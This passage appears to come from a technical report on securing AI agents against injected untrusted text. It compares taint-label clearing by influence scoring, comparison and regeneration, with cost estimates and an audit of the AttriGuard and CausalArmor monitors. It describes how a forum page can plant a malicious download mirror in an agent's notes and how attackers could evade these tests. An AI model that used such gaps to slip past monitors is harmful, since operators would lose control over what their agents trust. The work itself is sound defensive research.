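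A note also affects later actions, so its label matters more. Suppose the system has wrongly marked the backup note as trusted. When the supervising agent proposes to download from the mirror, CausalArmor would not score the note, because it scores only the user's request and untrusted text. It would therefore miss the source of the mirror's name. If the note had kept its taint label, CausalArmor could compare the note's influence with that of the user's request and might stop the download. The delay may also make it harder for an attacker to adapt, since attackers usually cannot read the agent's private notes. But the owner of a malicious mirror would at least see when someone downloads from it.

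### What the attacker can influence

Scoring, comparison and regeneration give an attacker different things to aim at:

| Method | Basis for removing the label | What the attacker can try to influence | Result if the attacker succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring | A low score for the untrusted text | The score | The original note stays in use as trusted |
| Comparison | No important difference between notes written with and without the text | The size, frequency or kind of difference | The original note stays in use as trusted |
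| Regeneration | The new note comes from trusted context alone | The conditions that keep the context and procedure clean | Untrusted influence enters the new note |

Scoring includes the attacker's text in the calculation that decides whether the text mattered. Comparison is harder to manipulate because one group of notes comes from clean context. But the attacker still influences the other group, and can avoid detection by causing a change that is too rare to detect in the number of runs or that the measure ignores. If a language model judges the differences, it must read notes that may contain the attacker's words, and Nasr and colleagues warn that such models can be fooled. Exact comparison of details such as addresses avoids this risk but cannot detect a change in tone.

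Regeneration does not require anyone to recognise the attack, so careful wording gains the attacker nothing. The attacker would have to break a condition that regeneration depends on, such as correct labels. They could do this by getting a false claim into a source that the system trusts.

Excluding or weakening untrusted text can also remove something the agent needs. He et al. measured a related loss by comparing two ways of using AttriGuard's rewritten text. In one, the agent acted on the original text, and the rewritten text served only to check its actions. In the other, the agent acted directly on the rewritten text. Both versions stopped every fixed attack in the test. Without an attack, the agent completed 70.59 per cent of its tasks when it acted on the original text and 61.76 per cent when it acted on the rewritten text. Regeneration withholds the untrusted text altogether, so the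 loss could be greater for notes that depend on outside information.

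## What the tests cost and in what order to run them

Regeneration gives an attacker the least to exploit, and it takes little compute because the model writes only one more note. Most of the other tests run the model several times per note, either to score the finished note or to generate a new one. Scoring is usually much faster, because the model processes all the note's tokens in one pass, while generating a 300-token note takes 300 steps.

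### Counting the model calls

If an agent read ten untrusted sources before writing a note, leave-one-out takes 11 scoring passes, one with the full context and one without each source. ContextCite takes 32 passes, each with random parts of the context removed, and the same passes work for every statement in the note. Cohen-Wang and colleagues estimate that this takes 32 times the compute of the original response, although the passes can run in parallel. Regeneration takes one generation, and comparing groups of notes takes one generation for each note in each group.

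Siddiqui and colleagues' label search needs at most one scoring pass for each possible label, plus one for the full context. If every source has its own label, each added source doubles the number of possible combined labels, so ten sources can produce 1,024. With only the labels T and U, all untrusted sources share one label, so the search has to check only the trusted context alone, whether there are ten untrusted sources or a thousand. If a system ranks its sources on a single five-level scale, the search needs at most four checks.

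The same shortcut works for scoring. With a two-label system, it doesn't matter which of the ten pages influenced the note, so a tester can remove them all together and use 2 passes instead of 11. Scoring each page separately is still useful for finding the page responsible.

*Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm that estimates the effect of removing each token from a prompt. The number of calls doesn't grow with the prompt's length. For an error proportional to ε, it is proportional to √log(1/ε) / ε, which is about 215 for ε = 0.01, before a constant factor. The method could save a lot of work when scoring every token in a 30,000-token prompt, but none when scoring ten whole pages. Each call also takes more computation than an ordinary scoring pass, and the error guarantee assumes that the combined effects of removing many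 tokens are small by a formal measure. The experiments used a model with only 1 billion parameters.

### What caching and smaller models save

A server can reuse the intermediate results in its KV cache when a later prompt repeats the same text. *Can I Buy Your KV Cache?* (2026) explains that reuse is exact only when the new prompt begins with that text, because the results for each token depend on everything before it. Removing a source therefore forces the server to recompute everything after it, which is very little for the last source and almost everything for the first. *AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) reports that caching saves about half the computation of leave-one-out over all the sources.

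Siddiqui and colleagues suggest ordering the documents by label, with the untrusted ones last, so that the check can drop the end of the prompt and reuse the cached results for everything before it. An agent's history is chronological, however, so trusted text often follows an untrusted page. If the check removes that page, the server must recompute the text after it, because the cached results for that text may depend on the page. Regenerating from just before the agent opened the page avoids this problem, because everything up to then is the unchanged beginning of the original prompt.

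The computation needed for scoring is roughly proportional to the model's size, so a model with 8 billion parameters needs about a ninth as much as one with 70 billion. Kim and colleagues also score all the removals at once on a 12-billion-parameter model, which cuts the waiting time to about that of one pass but doesn't reduce the total computation.

Liu and colleagues combine caching and small models with a two-stage search. For a document of ten paragraphs, they might remove each paragraph in turn, keep only the two with the highest scores, and then remove each sentence in those two in turn. With ten sentences per paragraph, that takes 30 removals instead of 100, and the last 20 use a much shorter context. Their combined methods were up to 300 times faster than plain leave-one-out. But they measured accuracy by how well the fast methods found the few sources with unusually high scores.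 A system that removes taint labels relies on the low scores, and a method that finds the strongest sources can still make many mistakes among the weak ones.

### Measured times

Xu and colleagues timed *Sightline* and its competitors on 50 recorded calls per model, using one graphics processor and processing one call at a time. The table gives medians. Its middle column shows what each method would need for a note with ten untrusted sources.

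| Method | Model runs for ten sources | Measured time |
|---|---|---|
| *Sightline* | 1 pass | 0.12–0.20 s per call |
| AT2 | 1 pass | 0.06–0.16 s per call |
| AttnTrace | 30 passes | 0.11–0.21 s per call |
| Leave-one-out | 11 passes | 1.5–2.8 times *Sightline* |
| ContextCite | 32 passes | 1.5–2.8 times *Sightline* |
| Geometric Information Flow | 1 forward pass and 8 recompute-and-backward passes | 7–14 times *Sightline* |
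| Judgement by a large model | 10 judgements | 12.9 s per input and labeller |

The low figures for the removal methods would not hold for notes. The programs in the *Sightline* data had fewer than two inputs per call on average, so leave-one-out usually needed only two or three passes. Two inputs have only four possible subsets, so most of ContextCite's 32 random removals would have been repeats, which may explain its speed. With ten sources, leave-one-out would take closer to 11 times as long as *Sightline*. An agent's context may also be far longer than these programs' prompts, which would slow every method.

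Each judgement by a large model used about 10,400 tokens and cost $0.041. Qwen3-8B, a small model, took 0.7 seconds per judgement, but in more than 98 per cent of cases it classified the input as having reached the output, so a system that relied on it would remove almost no labels. For the replacement method, writing the alternative text took another 16.2 seconds and cost $0.015 per input.

NeuroTaint works on finished runs, so the user doesn't have to wait for it. Cai and colleagues report that it added an average of 0.25 seconds per execution unit, which seems to mean one run of a test scenario. Its queries to a language model about influence averaged 457 tokens.

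### A budget for 1,000 notes a day

Suppose a company's agents write 1,000 notes a day, each after reading ten untrusted sources. One model labeller that judges every source separately would make 10,000 judgements a day, which would cost about $410. Three labellers, as in the *Sightline* study, would cost $1,230. A single labeller would take almost 36 hours to make its judgements one after another, so the company would need to run at least two judgements at a time to keep up. Asking once per note whether any untrusted text reached it might cost closer to $41, but each judgement would involve more text, and Xu and colleagues did not test that question.

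The cost estimates for regeneration assume a trusted context of 10,000 tokens, another 2,000 for each untrusted source, and a 300-token note. Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* lists Claude Opus 5 at $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. Regenerating one note from the trusted context alone then costs $0.05 for input and $0.0075 for output, or $57.50 a day for all 1,000 notes. If the model reasons for 1,000 tokens before writing each note, that adds $25 a day.

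Repeated runs cost far more. If 300 pairs of notes all match, the page probably changes fewer than about 1 per cent of notes. Each pair needs one note from the full context and one from the trusted context, so testing a single stored note costs $64.50. Because the same two prompts recur 300 times, caching can cut this to about $10.70, provided that the runs follow one another quickly. Anthropic charges 25 per cent extra to store a prompt for five minutes, then a tenth of the normal input price each time Opus 5 reads it from the cache. For the newer Opus 5.5, it charges only a twentieth of the normal input price for cached text.

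| Work | Notes covered | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|
| One labeller, judging each source | 1,000 | $410 |
| One regeneration per note | 1,000 | $57.50 |
| 300 pairs per note, with caching | 5 | $54 |
| 300 pairs per note, with caching | 1,000 | $10,700 |

So the company could regenerate all 1,000 notes for about the price of testing five thoroughly. Regenerating them would produce notes written from trusted context, whereas the $410 labeller would produce only judgements about the old ones.

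These prices cover only the call that writes the note. A deep replay also repeats every model call between the untrusted read and the note. If there are 20 such calls and each costs as much as one regeneration, each replay costs $1.15, and 300 replays without the page cost $345. Replays with the page cost extra.

### Storage and delay

Saving the full text of a 30,000-token context takes roughly 120 kilobytes, or about 44 gigabytes a year for 1,000 notes a day, which costs little to store. Saving the model's cached results costs far more, since they can take around 150 kilobytes per token, or more than 4 gigabytes per note. It makes more sense to store the text and recompute those results when needed. Deep replays may also need copies of a server from before the agent changed it, which could be much larger than the text or the cached results. The company also has to protect the saved text,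 because it may include private emails or passwords that the note leaves out.

An operator who runs an open model can avoid some recomputation by recording *Sightline*'s measurements as the model writes. For Qwen3-8B, this added 2.1 per cent to the median generation time. The 3,456 measurements for each source take up about 14 kilobytes, so those for ten sources need about as much space as the text.

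Delay matters only when another agent needs the note soon, because the system can store the original immediately under its taint label and add a trusted version later. Anthropic offers half-price batch processing for requests that can wait. This would suit the backup note, since the supervising agent will not read it until the next night's run. An agent that needs a trusted note for its next step would have to wait for a full-price generation.

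### The order of work

The system doesn't need to test a note until some later use requires a trusted one. Until then, it can leave the note's taint label in place, because many notes are useful with their labels, for example as background for a summary that a person will read. CausalArmor similarly computes no scores until there is a consequential action.

Waiting to regenerate a note until a trusted version is needed raises the cost from about $0.0125 to $0.0575, because the cached context will have expired. Waiting is still cheaper overall if fewer than about 22 per cent of notes will ever need a trusted version. Otherwise the company should regenerate every note as soon as the agent has written it, which also spares later agents the delay.

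When a later use needs a trusted note, the system should regenerate the note before running any influence test. If the new note is good enough, nobody has to find out what shaped the old one. The system can judge whether it is good enough from trusted text alone, by checking it against a fixed list of what it must contain. For the backup note, the list might include a start time, a disk limit, a download source and a checksum step.

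Some notes will fail that check because they rely on a fact that only a stranger supplied. If the usual server is down and the repair needs the forum's mirror, 300 runs would only confirm that the mirror came from the forum. The company still needs to know whether the mirror is genuine, which a person who knows the software can check.

Repeated runs make more sense when the original wording has to stay, as in a record of what the agent did, and it is unclear whether the untrusted text affected it. Even then, the tester should first compute one score with all the untrusted text removed. If the score is high, repeated runs aren't needed, and the note keeps its label or goes to a reviewer. A low score could mean the test missed an effect, so the tester should go on to repeated runs, which can also stop early. If the untrusted text causes an important change in one note out of five, and that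 change never happens by chance, 20 pairs of runs have a 99 per cent chance of revealing it and cost less than a dollar with caching.

Reviewers should concentrate on the notes that a test is about to clear. Cai and colleagues, who had a different purpose, did the reverse and sent a second model only the 203 flows that NeuroTaint had flagged. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the reviewer, the combination caught 89.5 per cent of the real flows and raised no false alarms. But the reviewer was never given the 13 flows that NeuroTaint missed, which are the dangerous ones when the aim is to remove taint labels.

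Suppose that 300 of the day's 1,000 notes need a trusted version, and that regeneration on demand is enough for 270 of them. A person reviews 25 of the remaining notes, and the other 5 go to repeated runs. If each review takes ten minutes at $60 an hour, the day costs about $17 for regeneration, $54 for repeated runs and $250 for review. A trusted list of approved mirrors would let more notes pass without review. Because review makes up more than three-quarters of the total cost, such a list could save more than a cheaper model.

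## Deciding whether to remove the taint label

Human review costs far more than a model call, so a company will want to remove the taint label from as many notes as it safely can without human review. Researchers have proposed several grounds for doing this, but they disagree about whether measured influence should count at all.

### Clearing taint only outside the model

*Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (Zha and Wang, 2026) takes the strictest position. It studies worms, which are attack texts that spread when one agent stores them and passes them on to others. The paper treats a model as contaminated from the moment it reads untrusted text. Everything the model writes afterwards is tainted, and only a procedure outside the model can clear the label. The paper's reason is that material influence is undecidable in general, meaning no procedure can correctly determine in every case whether a text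 materially influenced a model's later decisions.

That claim is too strong for a single note. A model with fixed weights assigns a definite probability to every possible note up to a given length, so testers could in principle compute these probabilities with and without the forum page and compare them. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible notes of 300 tokens, so in practice testers have to sample or approximate, and both methods can miss an influence. The claim is more plausible for an agent that can write and run any program with no time limit.

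The rule is still attractive even if the claim behind it is too strong, because a system that labels everything doesn't have to estimate influence, so an attacker has no estimate to fool. Zha and Wang accept that the rule will mark many harmless texts as tainted.

The rule doesn't specify the outside procedure. A language model that reads the forum page and declares the note clean would not qualify, because reading the page would taint that model too. An administrator who checks the mirror against the software maker's list might qualify. Regenerating the note is compatible with the rule because it doesn't remove a label; it produces a new note from a model that never read the page.

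### Accepting a note for its inputs or for a known error rate

The taint label can be removed from a regenerated note if the model saw no untrusted text when writing it. An auditor can check this in the saved prompt, and the conclusion holds however cleverly the attacker wrote the page. It fails if a source in the prompt has the wrong label, or if untrusted text helped select which clean draft the system stored. Kravchenko and colleagues, whose own system labels conservatively, regard methods for assigning narrower labels as complementary to theirs if those methods are sound. Regeneration can be a sound basis for removing the label, unlike a low influence score on the original note.

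Others would keep the original note if a calibrated test clears it, such as one that misses at most 1 per cent of true flows. The best argument is that the alternatives also make mistakes, usually at a rate nobody has measured. Tired reviewers approve things they shouldn't, and runbooks contain errors. A stated miss rate lets an operator weigh the risk against the drawbacks of keeping the label. The original note also retains details that a rewrite would lose.

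However, the rate applies only to cases like those used for calibration, and if most inputs reach the output, about one in ten cleared inputs may still have reached it. This approach therefore suits text that is untrusted only because nobody has vetted it, such as old internal documents. It is much less suitable for text from a public forum, where anyone can post.

### Graded and causal labels

A label with only two values treats a borrowed phrase and a borrowed download address alike. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes three directions for research on finer labels:

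- soft labels, which record how much information an output carries about each labelled input
- causal labels, which come from removing or altering inputs and measuring how the distribution of the agent's actions changes
- labels based on a simplified algorithm that reproduces the model's internal workings, through which a system could track information in the usual way

Finer labels would let a policy depend on how a note is used later. A company could accept slight influence in a note that someone reads for background, but none in a note used to decide where to get software. However, as with choosing among clean drafts, the number of bits does not measure the harm. Leaving out the checksum step carries at most one bit from the forum page, while a harmless paragraph copied from the same page could carry hundreds. A workable policy would need to account for both the amount of information and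 the part of the note it affected.

The paper also suggests using authenticated sources. If the software maker had signed a list of mirrors, the system could verify who published it and might give the list a less restrictive label. But a signature does not show that the content is safe or correct, so the policy still has to authorise the change.

### A ceiling declared in advance

APPA, the system built by Kravchenko and colleagues, limits how much trust an automatic procedure can grant. It lets a company connect tools before it has labelled them all. An unlabelled tool's output counts as unknown, and work continues until some action depends on whether that output is trusted. The system then runs a cast, a registered procedure that assigns the missing label. The operator declares beforehand the most trusted label that each cast may assign:

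new label = existing label ∧ λ, where λ ≤ ceiling

Here λ is the label the cast assigns. Lower labels are more restrictive, and ∧ combines two labels by keeping the restrictions of both. Even if an attacker causes the cast to assign the wrong label, the result cannot be less restrictive than the ceiling. If no cast applies, the system blocks the action.

The ceiling applies only to sources that had no label. A cast cannot raise a label that the system has already established, so APPA would not use one to clear the backup note. An operator could still borrow the idea for influence tests, for instance by adding a middle label for notes that an agent may summarise but not act on. A test could raise a note to that level at most, so an attacker who fooled the test could only get the note included in a summary.

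APPA can also permit a use without changing any label. It does this through a "ruling", in which an authority approves one tool call with its exact arguments. The authority can be a person, a fixed rule or another model, and the operator limits in advance what it may approve. For example, an administrator could approve a single download from the forum's mirror, and the note would stay untrusted for every later use.

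Alternatively, the agent can read the page in a temporary branch of the conversation and return only values in a fixed format, much as in FIDES. An attacker can still choose a false value that fits the format, so the operator must decide separately whether to trust the returned values.

The APPA experiments suggest that an agent can do useful work even if labels never loosen. No attack succeeded in 1,320 runs, and the agents completed between 64 and 91 per cent of tasks, depending on the benchmark and model. On a set of corporate tasks, one model completed 88 per cent with the full system and 35 per cent without the part that suggests how to resolve a refusal. The 1,320 runs are weaker evidence than the total implies, because they repeat only 44 task designs, 20 of which the APPA team wrote itself.

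### Endorsement and robust declassification

A system endorses text when it removes the text's taint label and keeps the text. Cecchetti, who has classified ways endorsement can go wrong, considers it necessary in real systems but warns that unrestricted use can compromise them. The main principle for controlling endorsement comes from work on its counterpart, declassification, which is the deliberate release of secret information.

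Zdancewic and Myers (2001), in *Robust Declassification*, introduced the requirement that attackers should control neither what a system releases nor whether it releases anything. Myers, Sabelfeld and Zdancewic, in *Enforcing Robust Declassification and Qualified Robustness*, illustrate it with a program of one line:

if x then y := declassify(z)

The program copies the secret z into the public variable y if x is true. An attacker who can change x controls whether the program releases a secret, and one who can replace z with another secret controls which secret it releases. The declassification is robust only if the attacker can do neither.

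Myers and colleagues apply a similar restriction to endorsement. One program that their checker rejects begins like this, where the attacker controls both x and z:

if x then y := endorse(z)

The program later releases a secret if y is true. The checker objects because attacker-controlled data decides whether the endorsement takes place. A system that clears notes by their influence scores has the same structure:

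if score(note, forum page) < threshold then trusted note := endorse(note)

The score depends on the forum page, so whoever wrote the page can affect whether the system endorses the note. They can also affect what it endorses, because the note contains their mirror. Calibration sets the threshold but does not change who influences the score. The theorem of Myers and colleagues shows why such a test is a weak basis for security, though it concerns simple programs that handle secrets and does not prove that any particular test will fail.

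A system that always regenerates the note has no such condition.

Some endorsements are safe even though an attacker chooses the value. Myers and colleagues analyse an endorsed value as if it could be anything, and ask whether the program would still be secure. In their example, a customer picks which of two confidential items to buy, and the seller doesn't mind which. By that standard, a company could endorse a choice among five mirrors it has already approved, but not an address written as free text. The program could endorse a number from 0 to 5 on every run, with 0 meaning that no approved mirror was named. The forum page would then not affect whether an endorsement happens, and at worst it could select an approved mirror or none.

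### Influence and authority

Even a test that nobody has manipulated measures only influence, but a policy for removing the label should also depend on whether that influence was permitted. *Influence Is Not Authority* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) measured how far influence and permission differ. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay Alice and leaves it to find her account number with a banking tool. The tool's output has to influence the payment, but it is not permitted to change the recipient.

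They built 24 cases, six each for sending money, sending email, adding someone to a calendar event and adding someone to a Slack workspace. Each case had one version in which the user's request supplied a detail the action needed, and another in which a legitimate tool supplied it. The action was identical in both. They also scored an action the user had not authorised, such as paying Mallory instead of Alice.

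The score followed CausalArmor's comparison between the user's request and untrusted text. Lower scores look more like an attack.

| | Llama-3.3-70B as scorer | Gemma-3-12B as scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Average change when the detail moved from user to tool | −1.18 | −1.01 |
| Cases where this move looked more like an attack | 24 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average change when the action became unauthorised | −0.53 | −0.46 |
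| Cases where the unauthorised action looked more like an attack | 17 of 24 | 23 of 24 |
| Cases where the harmless move changed the score more | 23 of 24 | 14 of 24 |

The harmless move had a larger average effect than the unauthorised action with both scorers, and the confidence intervals for the difference exclude zero. With Gemma, though, the unauthorised action had at least as large an effect in 10 of the 24 cases.

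The score measured influence well, as at least 96 per cent of the change came from the detail that had moved. It also gave some information about attacks, since unauthorised actions scored worse on average, but no threshold cleanly separated them from authorised ones. When Ahad and colleagues set the threshold to raise no false alarms, it caught 12 of 48 unauthorised actions with Llama and 18 of 48 with Gemma.

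The situation also arises outside constructed cases. In 29 decisions from ordinary benchmark tasks, the user's request was the dominant influence in 75 per cent of cases where the user had supplied the needed detail, but in only 17 per cent of cases where the agent had to look it up.

Having a language model reason about the influential text only partly helped. AgentWatcher, a monitor that works this way, flagged 4 of 24 authorised actions and 21 of 24 unauthorised ones when the outside text agreed with the user. When the text conflicted with the user's request, AgentWatcher flagged every action, authorised or not. In a separate test on 200 inputs, it reduced the attack success rate from 16 per cent to zero, but task completion fell from 60 to 28 per cent.

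#### The audit of AttriGuard

AttriGuard automatically passes a call that the agent repeats exactly after reading the reworded outside text, and can send other calls to a second model for review. Ahad and colleagues ran it 240 times on each kind of action:

| | Authorised actions | Unauthorised actions |
|---|---|---|
| Passed automatically | 70 | 138 |
| Reached the review | 169 | 101 |
| Blocked at the review | 112 (66%) | 86 (85%) |
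| Blocked overall | 113 (47%) | 87 (36%) |

The review was stricter with unauthorised actions, but fewer of them reached it. The overall difference in blocking could be due to chance, because the confidence interval runs from unauthorised actions being blocked 36 percentage points less often to 15 points more often. The audit therefore does not show that AttriGuard favours attacks. It also does not establish why the agent so often chose the same unauthorised call again.

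AttriGuard did better in complete runs than these figures might suggest. Ahad and colleagues tested 14 tasks in 420 runs. When the outside text contained a conflicting instruction, the unauthorised outcome occurred in 17 of 70 runs without AttriGuard and 2 of 70 with it. The outcome the user had authorised occurred in 38 runs without it and 47 with it, a difference that could be due to chance. The team had predicted that AttriGuard would reduce authorised outcomes more when the text conflicted with the request than when it agreed, but found the opposite.

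In 12 of 13 runs where AttriGuard blocked the unauthorised action, the agent went on to do what the user wanted, but in all nine runs where it blocked an authorised action, the user did not get the intended outcome. A flaw in the tested version could also make it skip the check on the next tool calls after an intervention. This left 18 of 168 sensitive calls unchecked, and two of those 18 produced the unauthorised outcome. A small patch restored the check.

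Ahad and colleagues also found that success at a task can hide a changed action. They had three models repeat single decisions from recorded runs, giving 78 combinations of model and decision. In 23 of these, the task still passed although the action or its immediate effect had changed, and in 22 of the 23 the model had used the right tool. Similarly, a company that accepts a backup note because the next backup succeeded might not notice if the agent had downloaded the program from the forum's mirror.

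#### Limits of the study

The code for CausalArmor was not available, so Ahad and colleagues rebuilt its score from the published description. With their version, 3.4 per cent of attacks succeeded, compared with the 0.5 per cent Kim and colleagues had reported with the same agent model. The two teams may have used different attacks, and the higher figure applies more to the published formula than to the original software.

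The 24 cases isolate one change and do not show how often the problem arises in practice. The team also supplied the unauthorised actions for scoring instead of waiting for an agent to choose them. The complete runs used one fixed conflicting instruction, which an attacker could probably improve on.

#### What this means for notes

A legitimate note can have a high influence score. If the employee had asked the agent to find a working mirror on the forum, the mirror's name would have to come from the forum page, just as Alice's account number has to come from the banking tool. Someone would still need to check the address, because permission to look on the forum would not make the forum reliable.

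Nor does the absence of influence prove that a note is correct, since the runbook itself may be out of date.

### The backup note for a person and for an agent

Whether to remove a label depends on the harm that could follow and on what the label costs to keep. A simple rule is to remove it from part of a note if

chance of harm × chance that nobody notices × loss < cost of keeping the label

The following numbers are invented to show how the rule works:

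- Running a doctored program costs the company $200,000.
- The forum's mirror has a 1 per cent chance of supplying a doctored copy, and the usual server has a 0.01 per cent chance.
- Comparing the checksum with the software maker's published value catches 95 per cent of doctored copies.
- A wrong start time or disk limit costs $1,000. The chance that the forum page made it wrong is 0.01 per cent for the start time and 0.5 per cent for the disk limit.
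- An agent follows the note exactly. A person notices four problems in five without a label, and all of them with one.
- For each part of the note, keeping the label costs $10 if an agent needs to act on it, because someone must review it for ten minutes. It costs $0.50 if a person is reading, for 30 seconds of extra care.

The mirror and the missing checksum step cannot be judged separately, because each makes the other more dangerous. If an agent follows the note, the expected loss from a doctored program is:

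| | No checksum step | With checksum step |
|---|---|---|
| Forum's mirror | $2,000 | $100 |
| Usual server | $20 | $1 |

The next table gives the mirror and the omission the benefit of the doubt by assuming that the other problem has been fixed:

| Part of the note | Expected loss without a label, agent | Agent: remove the label? | Expected loss without a label, person | Person: remove the label? |
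|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Start time | $0.10 | Yes | $0.02 | Yes |
| (b) Disk limit | $5 | Yes | $1 | No |
| (c) Mirror | $100 | No | $20 | No |
| (d) Missing checksum step | $20 | No | $4 | No |

The label on the disk limit should stay for the person but not for the agent, even though the agent is more likely to act on a mistake. This is because warning the person costs only $0.50, while the agent would have to wait for a $10 review.

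If a person will read the note, the company should keep the original. The mirror may be useful, and the reader can check it before using it. The company can remove the label from the start time, but it should put a warning on the whole note that required steps may be missing, because a missing step has no line to label.

For an agent, regenerating the note is better than removing the labels or reviewing the note. It costs about $0.06 and restores the usual server and the checksum step, so only the $1 risk from that server remains. Clearing the first two parts of the original and reviewing the other two would cost about $25 in reviews and expected losses and leave the same $1 risk.

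The calculation changes if the usual server is down and another failed backup would cost $500, because regenerating the note without the mirror then leads to that loss. Using the mirror with the checksum step but no review has an expected loss of $100. If a $10 review catches 95 per cent of malicious mirrors, the expected total falls to $15, so the company should pay for the review. Approving only this download would let the repair go ahead without making the mirror trusted in later notes.

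By the same arithmetic, a calibrated test could be enough in some cases. Suppose that one in ten cleared inputs influenced the text, and that one in a hundred of those influences is harmful. The chance of harm is then 0.1 per cent. For a start time, the expected loss is $1, which is less than the cost of a review. For a line that chooses where an agent gets software, with no checksum step, the expected loss is $200. But if an attacker wrote the page to pass the test, nearly every missed influence could be harmful. Even if still only one in ten cleared inputs had influenced the text, the expected loss for the start time would rise to $100, and the label should stay.
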